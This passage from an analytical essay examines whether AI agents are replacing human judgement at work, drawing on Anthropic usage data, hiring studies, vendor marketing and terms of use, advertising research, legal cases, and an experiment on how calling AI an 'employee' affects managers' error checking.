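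Businesses that build Claude into their own software use a programming interface instead, and about 75% of that traffic was automation in November 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) presented a similar figure from an earlier report as the share of companies that delegate whole tasks. But Anthropic samples exchanges, not companies, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. The figure was also bound to be high because there is often nobody to reply when a program sends the request, though a clerk might still check every result afterwards. Automation's share of this traffic dropped sharply in February 2026. Programming work had been moving to the interface from Claude.ai, so the drop may reflect a different mix of tasks more than a change in how businesses handle any particular task.

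A change in how people divide tasks between chat and AI agents can also hide a trend. Suppose people do 90 of every 100 tasks in a chat window, where 55% count as augmentation, and give the other ten to agents, where 25% do. Overall, 52% of the tasks are augmentation. If people later split their tasks evenly between chat and agents, the overall figure falls to 40%, while the chat figure stays at 55%. Claude.ai also isn't used mainly for work. In February 2026, 42% of its conversations were personal and 12% were coursework.

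The more serious problem is that the categories are based on how the conversation goes, not on who makes the decision. Suppose the loan officer asks Claude to assess an applicant, asks for more about a gap in employment, has the answer shortened and pastes it into the file. This would probably count as augmentation because it looks like task iteration, although she accepted everything of substance and so let Claude's output settle the matter. Her colleague gets a draft assessment with one instruction, then spends 15 minutes comparing it with the payslips and rewrites half of it. The colleague has used the AI as help, but the exchange would count as automation because Anthropic couldn't see the checking.

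### One prompt instead of thirteen rounds

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used a measure that comes closer to capturing judgement. Software rated how much each conversation left for Claude to decide, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (an extreme amount). Translating a document leaves little to decide because the original text largely determines the translation, whereas building a website leaves a lot.

The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, an agent that people mostly use for programming, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

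Over 13 rounds, a writer has 13 chances to object to the angle or the examples. If she gives Claude a single prompt, it chooses them all, and she exercises judgement only if she reads the result critically. People who use Claude Code may already be more comfortable delegating, so the product may not cause the whole difference. But agents will probably make more of these small choices as they take on more work.

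Other results in the same series point towards assistance. In February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with one instruction, though people who dislike working with Claude may have stopped using it before then. In the June report, conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those about tasks from the worst-paid. Anthropic concludes that this looks more like assistance than replacement. Consistent with this, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that human oversight is most valuable on the most complex tasks, where Claude tends to struggle.

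But people don't follow that advice consistently. They left Claude the most to decide on the kinds of output that took the most computing, such as apps. These are often also the hardest to check.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic is an extreme case of how agents change a workplace. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, who could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later, agents that employees directed ran for six hours for every hour employees worked.

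An engineer who runs ten agents at once adds ten agent hours for each of her own, whether the agents are solving a hard problem or making no progress. So a ratio of six agent hours to one human hour doesn't mean that agents do six-sevenths of the work. It is a better measure of how thinly engineers have to spread their attention.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out the assumptions, which include a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and the results for each department:

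| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading all the output would take non-technical staff as a whole about half the working week. It would take an engineer more than the 168 hours in a week. If she read for ten hours a week, she would see about 2% of it.

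Nobody needs to read everything a programming agent writes, since much of it is tests and intermediate steps. A good manager doesn't read every email her staff send either. Leaving most output unread may be sensible if checks are worthwhile only where errors are likely or serious. But somebody has to know which 2% to read. Some employees have set up agents to sort other agents' requests or review their output. This saves time, but the engineer is then like a loan officer whose software chooses which 20 files she looks at carefully.

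The agents are not yet good at sorting urgent requests from minor ones. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This could be reassuring, because an agent that stops to ask gives someone a chance to decide, but it also puts pressure on people to answer quickly. In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, overload and urgency both shift real control to the subordinate, and these employees face both. The pressure is unnecessary if idle agents cost the business nothing, and Hochstein points out that the paper doesn't discuss whether they do.

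So far, code quality doesn't seem to have fallen. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes how 192 engineers who adopted agents compared with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and engineers later deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. Wilmers and colleagues warn that engineers did not adopt agents at random. People also reverse code only when they notice something wrong with it, so the result would be the same whether agents wrote good code or nobody had time to find the faults.

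Employees now use 22% of their interactive Claude sessions to manage agents, up from 10%. One team used to write short text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 its members began having AI write the text, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. They no longer choose each greeting, but they have gained influence over how Claude writes in general. They still exercise judgement, but indirectly, and it depends on the tests covering whatever could go wrong.

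Outsiders have reason to be wary of the paper. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the paper and its framing, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Anthropic hopes other firms will use agents widely, so it benefits from describing its own workplace as the future. But the estimate that its engineers can't read their agents' work is somewhat more believable, because it is unlikely to help sell agents. The estimate is weak evidence about ordinary firms, few of which build AI or have staff under what one employee called "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything.

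### Fewer new jobs, few lost ones

Anthropic interviewed 66 people at 58 American companies that use Claude. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they described few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. In most cases the company was growing and planned to hire fewer people than it once would have. In about a third, it left posts empty after people resigned.

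Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose companies for variety, from hedge funds to trucking firms, and don't claim the sample represents the economy. All the companies were paying customers, so firms that tried Claude and gave up would be missing. The interviews were anonymous, but a manager might still hesitate to tell a supplier about layoffs, so the count of two out of 58 may be too low.

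A few of the cases bear directly on judgement. At one company, an agent took over the human task of checking documents against approval rules, and the company then cut the number of human reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. If the rules are clear, the company may have lost very little, since matching a document to a rule takes less judgement than deciding whether the rule suits the case. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in such results by writing and defending the queries themselves. The executives have also lost analysts who might have told them a figure looked wrong.

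Other companies used AI to give people more to decide. Faisal describes firms that moved staff to tasks the models couldn't do, such as code review, strategic decisions and judging how to handle a sale. Junior lawyers at one law firm review AI drafts with senior lawyers to build the judgement they once gained by drafting, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. It is unknown whether this works as well as drafting.

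Neely observes that a hiring freeze needs no announcement and gives nobody a reason to object. This fits the idea, part of the displacement argument, that nobody chooses to hand decisions over. A company that dismissed its reviewers would have to explain who would check the documents, but it may not be asked if it never hired any.

At Anthropic the effect on junior staff was large. Their share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese report, adds that about a third of managers in machine learning, and a fifth in software engineering, said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The whole company tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments also tripled, they would have ended up with twice as many juniors as before, even though the junior share fell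 by a third.

### What payroll records show about young workers

The best-known evidence from outside the AI companies is a study of records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and employers adjusted mainly through the number of jobs rather than pay.

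The drop was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it, as we would expect if AI use were moving from assistance to replacement. But this finding isn't fully independent of the Economic Index, because the study uses the Index to distinguish automation from augmentation and so shares its weaknesses.

Sceptics attribute the drop to interest rates, which rose steeply from 2022, and to technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic and stopped recruiting at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this fairly well, because their result holds when they exclude technology firms or jobs that people can do from home. They also control for anything that hit all of a firm's staff equally, but not for a shock that fell hardest on trainees in certain jobs. When borrowing is expensive, for example, a firm may cut back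 first on junior programmers, who take years to repay the cost of training them. On this evidence, AI is a likely cause of at least part of the decline, but the researchers did not observe which firms had adopted AI for which tasks.

The Stanford team updated its work in August 2026, and Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) indicates that the main pattern remained. Anthropic's economists found a milder effect. TechInformed reports that their March 2026 paper found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but did find tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. Hiring can slow without raising an occupation's unemployment, because a graduate who doesn't get a junior analyst's job may take a different one or stay at university, and so not count as an unemployed analyst. Fortune (2026) reported that in July McCrory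 still saw no significant effect on the American labour market as a whole.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Outsiders can rarely check a company's claim that it is cutting jobs because of AI. Investors may welcome news that a firm has become more efficient, but not that it has lost customers or hired carelessly, so a firm may blame AI for cuts that have other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of excuse "AI washing". A firm might also hide a real replacement to avoid bad publicity, so announcements could either overstate or understate how much AI is replacing workers.

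Workers' own reports give a rough idea of the scale. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. With some 160 million people in work, 3% would be nearly five million, a large number but far from the collapse many had predicted. Workers can also be mistaken about why they lost a job, since someone whose employer blamed AI will probably repeat that explanation. A survey of workers may also miss people who haven't worked since they lost their jobs.

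To confirm an employer's claim that AI replaced a particular group of staff, a researcher would need to see what happened to their work afterwards. If AI agents now do it and the results are no worse, the claim was true. If the company sends the work abroad, rehires people at lower pay or stops doing it, AI was an excuse or a failed experiment. Few employers let outsiders check, so researchers can confirm very few individual layoffs, although they can say with some confidence that fewer young people are entering occupations exposed to AI. A layoff announcement by itself is poor evidence that a machine now makes the decisions.

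### Tasks or judgement

In much of the change in these workplaces, people give up a task but keep the judgement, as when an architect stops drawing by hand. People still mostly choose which projects to pursue, and employers seem to value that ability more than before. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge. Many respondents to Anthropic's own survey of its users said AI lacks judgement.

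Agents, however, are clearly taking over the choices made within a task. The steady figures for chat conversations don't count against this, because work has been moving out of chat. When someone gets a whole article from one prompt, Claude decides what to include and what to leave out, which is judgement in the ordinary sense. Most such choices are minor, and many people will be glad to be rid of them, but in a refusal letter or a patient's notes, what is left out can determine the outcome.

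The hardest judgement to track is whether a piece of work is good enough to use. Employees still have the formal authority to decide this, but an engineer who can read only 2% of what her agents write can properly judge only that 2%. For the rest, she relies on tests, other agents and the fact that nothing has gone badly wrong so far. This is where AI is most likely to be replacing human judgement while people still call it assistance.

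## What AI companies tell buyers, workers and users

The companies that sell AI also call it assistance in some places and replacement in others, often depending on who is listening. Salesforce and Microsoft are two examples. Salesforce, which makes software for dealing with customers, sells Agentforce, a set of AI agents for jobs such as customer service. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant that works by itself or inside programs such as Word. The quotations below come from Salesforce's press release *Introducing Agentforce 2.0* (2024), a guide for individual Copilot users that Microsoft (2026) published in August, and the terms of use for those users that Microsoft (2025) introduced the previous October.

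| Audience | Message | In the company's words |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and investors | AI supplies labour | "limitless workforce" (Salesforce, December 2024) |
| Workers | AI takes on what you have no time for | "on behalf of overwhelmed teams" (Salesforce, December 2024) |
| Users | AI can do the whole job | "Cowork does the work" (Microsoft, August 2026) |
| Readers of the terms | Check it yourself | "Always use your judgment" (Microsoft, October 2025) |

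The first two rows come from the same Salesforce press release, so the company wasn't hiding either message. But a finance director will probably notice the part about a workforce, while a tired call-centre worker will notice the part about help.

### Help and a workforce at once

When Salesforce announced Agentforce in September 2024, it wrote that the agents "augment employees", and then that this "limitless digital workforce" could "make decisions". Both can be true of an agent that settles small refund claims, which replaces the judgement of whoever used to settle them and may leave that person more time for difficult complaints. But a customer-service worker couldn't tell from the announcement which decisions she would still make.

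By December, Salesforce was promoting AI's ability to work without a person. It said existing "copilots" struggle with complex requests and can't act on their own, and offered "digital labor" instead. One of its examples of a complex request was personalised guidance on a job application, which takes judgement in the ordinary sense.

The word "labor" also suggests a much larger market. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told reporters that month that digital labour was a "multitrillion-dollar opportunity", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In an undated article, *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity*, he put it at $6 trillion and credited Salesforce with "cost savings" at thousands of companies. That is several times what the world spends on software in a year, so the figure presumably includes money that employers now spend on wages. The vendor of the loan software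 had the same reason to talk about replacement. In March 2025, Salesforce (2025) listed the Adecco Group, a staffing company, among the customers that had adopted its digital labour.

Artisan, a San Francisco company that sells AI sales agents, marketed them as replacements for workers rather than as helpers. Its billboards in late 2024 read "Stop Hiring Humans". The company was still hiring humans when it announced new funding the following spring, so the slogan is better evidence of how to get attention than of what the software could do.

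Employers use this language too. The American bank BNY has "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers. Lattice, which makes software for managing staff, announced in summer 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that Lattice had laid off 15% of its human staff, and that it dropped some of the "rights" it had planned for the AI ones after a backlash. Boston Consulting Group found that nearly a third of US, Canadian and EU managers presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth listed AI agents on the organisation chart. Matthew Kropp, who led the study, told Rogelberg that managers hoped this would make staff more willing to accept the technology.

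In principle, calling an agent an employee could make responsibility clearer. If each of BNY's digital employees has a named manager with time to supervise it, everyone knows whom to ask when it makes a mistake. An organization chart that lists an agent without a manager would make responsibility less clear.

### Finished work that you have to check

In spring 2026, people on Reddit noticed a line in Copilot's terms of use: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft also told users not to rely on it for important advice. Android Authority contrasted this with a Microsoft advertisement that offered Copilot to businesses as a way to come up with new strategies.

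The contrast is a little unfair. The terms are for individuals, and they don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells to organisations, unless that product's own terms say they do. The wording was also old. ITPro traces similar language to 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, Microsoft described that service as "for entertainment purposes" and told people not to use it "for advice of any kind". Digital Trends reported that in 2024 Microsoft changed a wider agreement to say that its AI services were no substitute for advice from humans.

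Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was for all uses, not just for fun. A spokesperson called the phrase in Copilot's terms "legacy language" and promised to change it in the next update, according to TechRound (2026). Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention the phrase in its summary of its 30 September changes to the agreement covering all its consumer products, although the Copilot terms are a separate document.

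Microsoft's 2025 terms make users "solely responsible" for any tasks that Copilot carries out on their behalf, and for the consequences. In its August guide, Microsoft explains that Cowork, the part of Copilot that handles longer tasks, can send emails, schedule meetings and manage files, and that the user approves "sensitive actions" first. If the 2025 terms cover Cowork, as their wording suggests, users are responsible even for steps they weren't asked to approve.

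In its August guide, Microsoft begins by promising to take people "from idea to finished work", but later encourages them to review all content before they make decisions or act on it. The work isn't finished if somebody still has to review all of it. The guide also has a long and fairly frank list of limitations, with a warning that Copilot may invent content that sounds reasonable.

Microsoft also explains there that it doesn't define Copilot's performance as accuracy because two people may disagree about how useful the same output is. Instead, it takes good performance to mean that Copilot "performs as users expect". This definition is sensible for a poem, but less so for a figure in a tax return. It also makes advertising part of the standard, because users get some of their expectations from advertising.

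Some of Microsoft's terms require a person to stay involved. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a version dated 30 September 2026 that bars decisions made "without appropriate human oversight" if they could seriously affect someone's finances, employment or legal position, among other things. The same version limits what a user can recover from Microsoft to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. Microsoft's separate code of conduct for businesses that build on its AI services calls for "meaningful human oversight".

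Refusing a loan clearly affects someone's finances, but the words "appropriate" and "meaningful" don't settle whether an officer with 2.4 minutes for each file provides enough oversight. If a bank keeps officers mainly to satisfy a clause like this, it has a reason to prefer set-up (c), where they sign 200 recommendations a day, because it is the cheapest arrangement that still includes a person. A clause meant to protect human judgement could therefore ensure only that an officer signs each recommendation.

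OpenAI has also sent different messages. When it launched its model GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised to put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". In usage policies that took effect that October, it ruled out tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". After some news reports said that ChatGPT would stop discussing such subjects, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed. A patient with no doctor to review the answer could therefore still get a detailed one about her blood thinner.

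### What 53 promotional videos contained

*Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) systematically analysed 53 promotional videos for 29 generative AI products, released between August 2022 and July 2024. The researchers chose products relevant to designers and other creative workers, and took most of the videos from the companies' own YouTube channels. They divided the videos into 248 segments, labelled what each one claimed and how, and sorted the labels into six patterns of hype.

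| Pattern | Videos | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Mystifying AI | 50 | Calls features "magic", exaggerates results or leaves out risks |
| Democratising AI | 23 | Promises that anyone can use it, or that it frees workers from dull tasks |
| Prophesying | 16 | Announces a new era, or promotes unfinished features as breakthroughs |
| Anthropomorphising | 15 | Calls the product a "copilot", "companion" or "muse" |
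| AI washing | 11 | Borrows the prestige of ChatGPT, or offers AI as a cure for everything |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggests that people without AI will miss out or become obsolete |

The first number is less striking than it looks, because a video counts as mystifying if it leaves out risks or compliance information. Only eight of the 53 videos included any claim about compliance or safety, so the other 45 could have qualified through that omission alone. Few advertisements for any product dwell on its risks.

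The clearest message to workers comes from the "democratising" category, in which some companies told them to "focus on what matters" and "let AI do the rest". Zhu and colleagues don't count these videos separately, but they report that the videos seldom mentioned job losses. The companies wanted to attract users whose own jobs might be at risk, so they had good reason to talk about relief from drudgery.

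The last row counts against part of the case that selling is the main danger. Hanna, co-author of *The AI Con*, says AI hype depends on the fear of missing out, but only about 15% of these videos appealed to fear, even counting appeals as mild as a waiting list. However, sellers may use fear more in meetings with managers than in videos for designers.

Some videos included warnings that few viewers would notice. One company wrote "not intended for medical use" in tiny print, and others said in small, pale lettering that the screens were simulated. Most videos mixed hype with useful information, and 17 gave technical details or showed the product working realistically.

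Another team might have got different counts, since one researcher did most of the labelling and the group settled doubtful cases by discussion. The sample is limited to English-language videos and Western products. It ends two months before Salesforce announced Agentforce, so it can't show whether companies have since moved from selling AI as a helper to selling it as an employee. The researchers didn't test how viewers reacted.

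### The assistant in the toolbar

Staff who never see the advertisements still get the same message in the programs they use. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI features that had recently appeared in 53 existing programs and apps, such as Slack, Photoshop and WhatsApp. They found these examples through their own use of the software, people they knew and an open call online. Because the sample isn't representative, they don't report how common each design is. Their main concern is the environmental cost of AI, so they were looking for ways companies push people to use it.

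Some AI companies present their software as an assistant. Many product names suggest a junior colleague, such as "Companion", "Analyst" and "Cocreator", and the note-taking program Notion offers help "Whenever you need me". Beignon and colleagues argue that this implies work of human quality while also preparing people for mistakes. An assistant needs a proper briefing, so users who get a poor result blame their own instructions and try again, which leaves them responsible for the result.

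This is an interpretation of screenshots, and nobody asked the users whom they blamed. It is plausible, though, and comparing AI to a human assistant leaves out the manufacturer. The owner of a calculator that gives a wrong answer blames the manufacturer, but a boss whose assistant makes a mistake blames the assistant or herself. The metaphor therefore fits well with terms of use that make the user solely responsible, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

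Human assistants also share some of the responsibility. They can object that a request makes no sense, explain afterwards what they did, and lose their jobs if they are careless. Software can now object and explain in some form, but it does not hold a job that it could lose.

Some of this language may be habit rather than strategy. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups in late 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including people who write companies' public communications. They found that these workers had little guidance on the risks of humanlike AI and had to rely on their own experience. Beignon and colleagues don't claim that designers set out to cause harm.

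### Where the law draws a line

American law doesn't generally stop a company from saying that its AI can replace people, but it forbids misleading customers. The best-known case about an AI professional concerns DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The settlement, which the commission finalized in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal services, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

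In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for systems that need a driver's constant attention. Tesla did tell drivers to pay attention, but the department argued that a disclaimer doesn't correct a misleading name by contradicting it. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against Tesla and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026 because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there. Tesla sued to have the finding overturned.

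The state has also passed AB 489, which since 1 January 2026 has forbidden companies to use titles, letters or phrases that imply that advice from an AI system comes from a licensed health professional. The law covers both what the system tells patients and how the company advertises the system. The boards that license doctors and nurses can enforce the law.

Better software would have helped DoNotPay, because a company may say that its product performs like a lawyer if it has good evidence. It wouldn't help a company accused under AB 489, because even a system that diagnoses better than any doctor has no licence. A patient who believes it has one will assume that some board can discipline it.

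These rules all work best against specific claims. A regulator can test whether software performs like a lawyer, but would struggle to disprove that a workforce is "limitless". American courts usually treat such boasts as puffery, meaning exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would take literally. Sellers therefore take less legal risk by being vague, even though specific claims would better help buyers understand which decisions still need a person.

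### What the companies can say for themselves

Companies accused of inconsistency can reasonably reply that their products both assist workers and replace them. The same agent can draft a refund decision for a clerk or issue the refund itself, depending on how the buyer sets it up. A company that called it only an assistant, or only a replacement, would misdescribe how some buyers use it.

Sellers can also say that the customer chooses how to use the product. The bank decided to give its officer 200 files a day. A Salesforce executive told the audience at the December 2024 launch that customers could audit everything that happens inside Agentforce, and SiliconANGLE adds that they could try out agents in a testing centre before using them. A customer who ignores such tools can't put all the blame on the seller.

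The argument from choice is weaker for people who have to use the software. Beignon and colleagues found AI features that were switched on by default, and prompts that let users refuse only temporarily, with buttons such as "maybe later". The exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off. In an office, the employer usually chooses, and the officer in (c) had no say in the 200 files.

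Finally, companies do warn people. The warnings are true and anyone can read them, but they apply equally to every answer, so they don't help people decide which answers to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, checking only the risky ones was the cheapest policy, and checking everything, as Microsoft advises, was the most expensive.

A warning about the particular output would be more useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest that advertisers label their demonstrations with notes such as "selected from 3 tries", which would let a buyer estimate how often the product fails. The equivalent for the loan officer would be a note on each recommendation identifying uncertain information, such as an income figure based on only three months of payslips.

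## How workers and the public read these messages

The way a company describes its AI can change what people believe about it and how carefully they check its work. Researchers have much more evidence for the effect on beliefs than for the effect on checking. A loan officer can think of her software as a colleague and still read every file, so the description harms applicants only if it makes her read less.

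### One set of documents, three authors

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the label given to AI changes how people check its work. Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's figures on AI "employees" come from the paper's survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In that survey, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% had AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

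About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had written them:

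- The manager had drafted them with an AI tool that she had recently started using.
- ALEX-3, "your AI employee", had drafted them. ALEX-3 had joined her team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also joined six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the chart.

Wiles and colleagues measured recall, the share of planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision, the share of her flags that marked real errors. They combined the two in a standard score called F1:

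F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a document set contains 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, her precision is 0.7, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 is about 0.47.

| | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Managers with AI on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
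| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility they took themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant across all the managers. The well-known results, on the right-hand side of the table, cover only managers whose organisations already list AI agents on a chart. Among them, the F1 score was 16% lower and requests for a second review were 44% higher when managers believed an AI employee had written the documents.

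Wiles and colleagues think the "AI employee" label matters only where it is credible. It may seem like just talk to managers unless their company has AI on its org chart, which makes the idea ordinary. Managers at companies with AI on the chart showed no similar decline when the author was the human Alex, so they don't seem to become less careful whenever a subordinate does the drafting.

### Asking someone else to look

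Of the managers who had been told about an AI tool, 98% asked for a second review when it was free, so the researchers added a stake. A manager who asked then gained three tickets if she had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had found more than half. In the subgroup, 72% of managers told about an AI employee asked for a review, compared with 50% of those told about an AI tool.

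In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles says managers who ask for help are "just kind of kicking it down the road." But the average manager in the subgroup found well under half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right decision. Estimates by Wiles and colleagues imply that how often managers in the subgroup made the right choice about whether to ask rose from roughly 51% to 68% with the AI employee.

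The extra reviews might make up for the weaker checking. Managers with the tool find 37% of the errors and half of them ask for a review, while managers with the AI employee find only 30% but 72% ask for a review. If a second reviewer found 37% of the remaining errors, the total found would be about 49% in both cases. No more errors would get through with the AI employee, but every 100 managers would ask for 22 more reviews. Second reviewers would find fewer errors if they also assumed that somebody else had read the documents properly.

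### How far to trust a subgroup

Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't randomly assign managers to companies. Managers whose companies had AI on the chart were more likely to work for firms with over 10,000 staff (31% compared with 17%), tended to be less senior and used AI more. The researchers found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by daily AI use, firm size or whether they worked in technology, but the companies could still differ in other ways. If several people usually review an AI agent's work at these firms, managers there may have learned to leave some errors for the next reviewer. The way their firms organise work, rather than the label, would then explain why they found fewer errors and asked for more reviews.

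The subgroup is also small. If it made up 23% of the final sample, it contained about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each description of the author. The AI employee label appears to have lowered F1 more in this subgroup than among other managers, but allowing for chance, the extra drop could be anywhere from under one point to 16 points on a 100-point scale. The corresponding difference in how managers assigned responsibility could be due to chance.

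Subgroups also give researchers more chances to find something by luck. Someone who divides a sample in ten unrelated ways and tests each at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Wiles and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look at this subgroup and registered their outcomes before the experiment, but they don't say in the paper that they registered the subgroup too.

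Finally, the three accounts differ in more than the label, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "employee". The manager had only recently started using the tool, but ALEX-3 had been on her team for six months, and she might reasonably check a drafter less closely after six months without trouble. She had also produced the drafts herself when she used the tool.

This is fairly good evidence that such a story has little effect on how most managers check documents in a short exercise. The evidence that it weakens checking at companies with AI on the organisation chart is suggestive, and a larger experiment on managers at those companies could settle whether it does.

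### The accountability wedge

Wiles told Dunham that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager at a company with an agent called Kevin told the researchers that when something goes wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

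Kevin can't lose a bonus or a job. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between whom people see as responsible and who can face consequences. In the subgroup, managers gave the AI 19% of the responsibility when it was called a tool and about 27% when it was called an employee. So the wedge existed even when the AI was called a tool, and calling it an employee seems to have widened it.

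Managers also shared out responsibility when the author was a person. Across the whole sample, they gave their team 35% of it when Alex had written the documents, compared with 21% when they had used the tool, ALEX-3. They kept slightly less for themselves when Alex was the author. But a company can retrain, move or dismiss Alex, whereas nobody bears the share that managers give to ALEX-3.

People can hold an AI more responsible for errors and still check its work about as well. Among managers at firms with 1,000 employees or fewer, the AI's share of responsibility rose by 5.5 points when it was labelled an employee, but the managers' F1 scores for finding errors hardly changed.

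Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who will answer for its mistakes. This is sensible but may not be enough. In the experiment, ALEX-3 already reported directly to the manager reviewing its work, yet managers in the subgroup still took less responsibility. An owner might also need to know in advance what will happen to her if the agent gets something wrong.

Other advisers disagree about the language. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability. The communications newsletter Confluence (2026) advises companies to focus on quality and accountability and to "leave the org charts alone". A company could follow most of both recommendations by giving an agent a job description and a human owner, but no name or place on the chart.

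### How the subgroup disappeared

BCG's public summary of the study, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention a subgroup, and neither does *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026), an MIT Technology Review article that repeats the figure.

Wiles and colleagues gave the figure as 16% in their March 2026 version and published a new version, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, on 1 July. Dunham reports that the figure in the new version is still about 16% and still applies only to the roughly 23% of managers whose organisations have AI on the chart. For most managers, according to Dunham, the label "barely" changed anything.

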